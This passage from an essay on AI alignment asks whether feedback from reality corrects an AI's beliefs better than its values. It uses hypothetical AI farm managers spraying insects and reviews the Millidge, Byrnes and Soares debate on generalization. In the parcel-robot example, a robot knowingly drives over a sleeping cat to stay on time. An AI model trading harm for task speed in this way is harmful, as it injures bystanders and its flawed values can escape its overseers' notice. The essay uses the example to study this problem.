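Someone might object that the two farm managers differ in their words or their values, not about a fact. They expect the same behaviour and the same nerve signals, so perhaps they just use the word "suffering" differently, like people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound. Or perhaps only one of them cares about what happens to insects. In either case, the example would be no exception to Yudkowsky's claim about beliefs.

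Carlsmith similarly thinks there may be no objectively right way to apply some of our concepts to new cases, and that the answers may depend partly on human habits of thought. He also suggests that borderline cases often matter less. For example, if we value life and come across a computer pattern that copies itself, there may be no answer to whether it is alive, but then we may have little reason to care.

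This is plausible for the word "alive" but less so for pain. A patient might have an operation under drugs that prevent all movement and any later memory of it. Whether the patient feels the knife doesn't depend on how the surgeon uses the word "pain", and it matters to the patient even if no instrument can detect it. A claim about something we can't observe can also be factual when nobody's feelings are involved. Bentham's Bulldog points out that some stars are now too far away for us ever to see but still exist, so anyone who thought they had vanished would be wrong.

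A sceptic could still insist that insects are different and that the AIs disagree only about values. This would save Yudkowsky's claim about beliefs, but it wouldn't help the insects, because nothing the second AI observes would lead it to stop spraying. The objection would matter more if moral truths were just truths about what people would value after ideal reflection. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, an AI could then find them by working out what people would value, which we can check. But that view of moral truths is another thing we can't check.

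### Using a belief and using a value

A bad value can go unused for a long time, like the parcel robot's false belief about Mill Lane. Suppose the robot cares more about being on time than about the safety of cats, but has never met a cat on the road. One morning it finds a cat asleep in front of it, and stopping would make it late. It drives on, expecting to kill the cat and arrive on time, and it does both. Reaching the wall at the end of Mill Lane would show the robot that its map was wrong, but killing the cat doesn't reveal any error, because the robot predicted the result correctly.

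People may retrain the robot, but only if someone notices what happened and cares about cats. So Yudkowsky's contrast holds between a belief that has not yet guided an action and a value that has never affected a choice, at least if the robot survives its first mistake.

Results can correct what an agent wants as a means to something else. If the robot wants a particular battery because it thinks that battery lasts longest, it will stop wanting that battery when it runs flat early. But the robot will still want to deliver parcels, because results don't correct what it wants as an end in itself.

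The belief that insects don't suffer is like the robot's attitude to cats, because an AI can rely on it a thousand times without being surprised. The claim that reality corrects beliefs better than values is therefore true of beliefs that affect what an agent observes, but not of beliefs like this one. This exception doesn't make an AI's values any safer, but it means that people may also have to get some of its beliefs right, since experience won't correct them.

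### Does alignment generalize further than capabilities?

*Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares. Steven Byrnes explains the argument in *Sharp left turn discourse*. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to make it happen. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. An AI that learned people's preferences could therefore know what they would think of plans that nobody can yet carry out, and it could ask them when it was unsure.

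On this view, much of the problem of giving an AI good values becomes a problem of giving it true beliefs about what people want. People can correct those beliefs through feedback as long as they know the answer. They can tell an AI today that they don't want a super-plague. But if the AI asks whether to spray the crops, they may reply, "Only if insects don't suffer." The AI would then know what they want but not whether to spray, because it can't check whether insects suffer.

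Byrnes has a different worry about Millidge's argument. He expects future AIs to come up with new ideas, select the best ones and build on them without help from people. This could lead to one ontological crisis after another. People would have expressed their wishes in the old concepts, and the AI would have to work out what those wishes meant in the new ones. People who didn't understand the new concepts might not be able to tell the AI whether its interpretation was right.

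Soares's view that capabilities generalize further also needs qualifying. Feedback from the world can make an AI better at engineering in new domains, but that gives us little reason to expect the AI to reach the right answer about insects. Byrnes suggests another way an AI might improve. He points out that people developed mathematics long before they had software to check proofs, by relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. That sense can improve with practice, even when nobody can supply the right answers, and an AI could develop it too and use it in philosophy.

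But Bentham's Bulldog warns that careful reflection may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong if the AI started from wrong assumptions. The second farm manager might design better poisons every year without ever becoming less confident that insects don't suffer.
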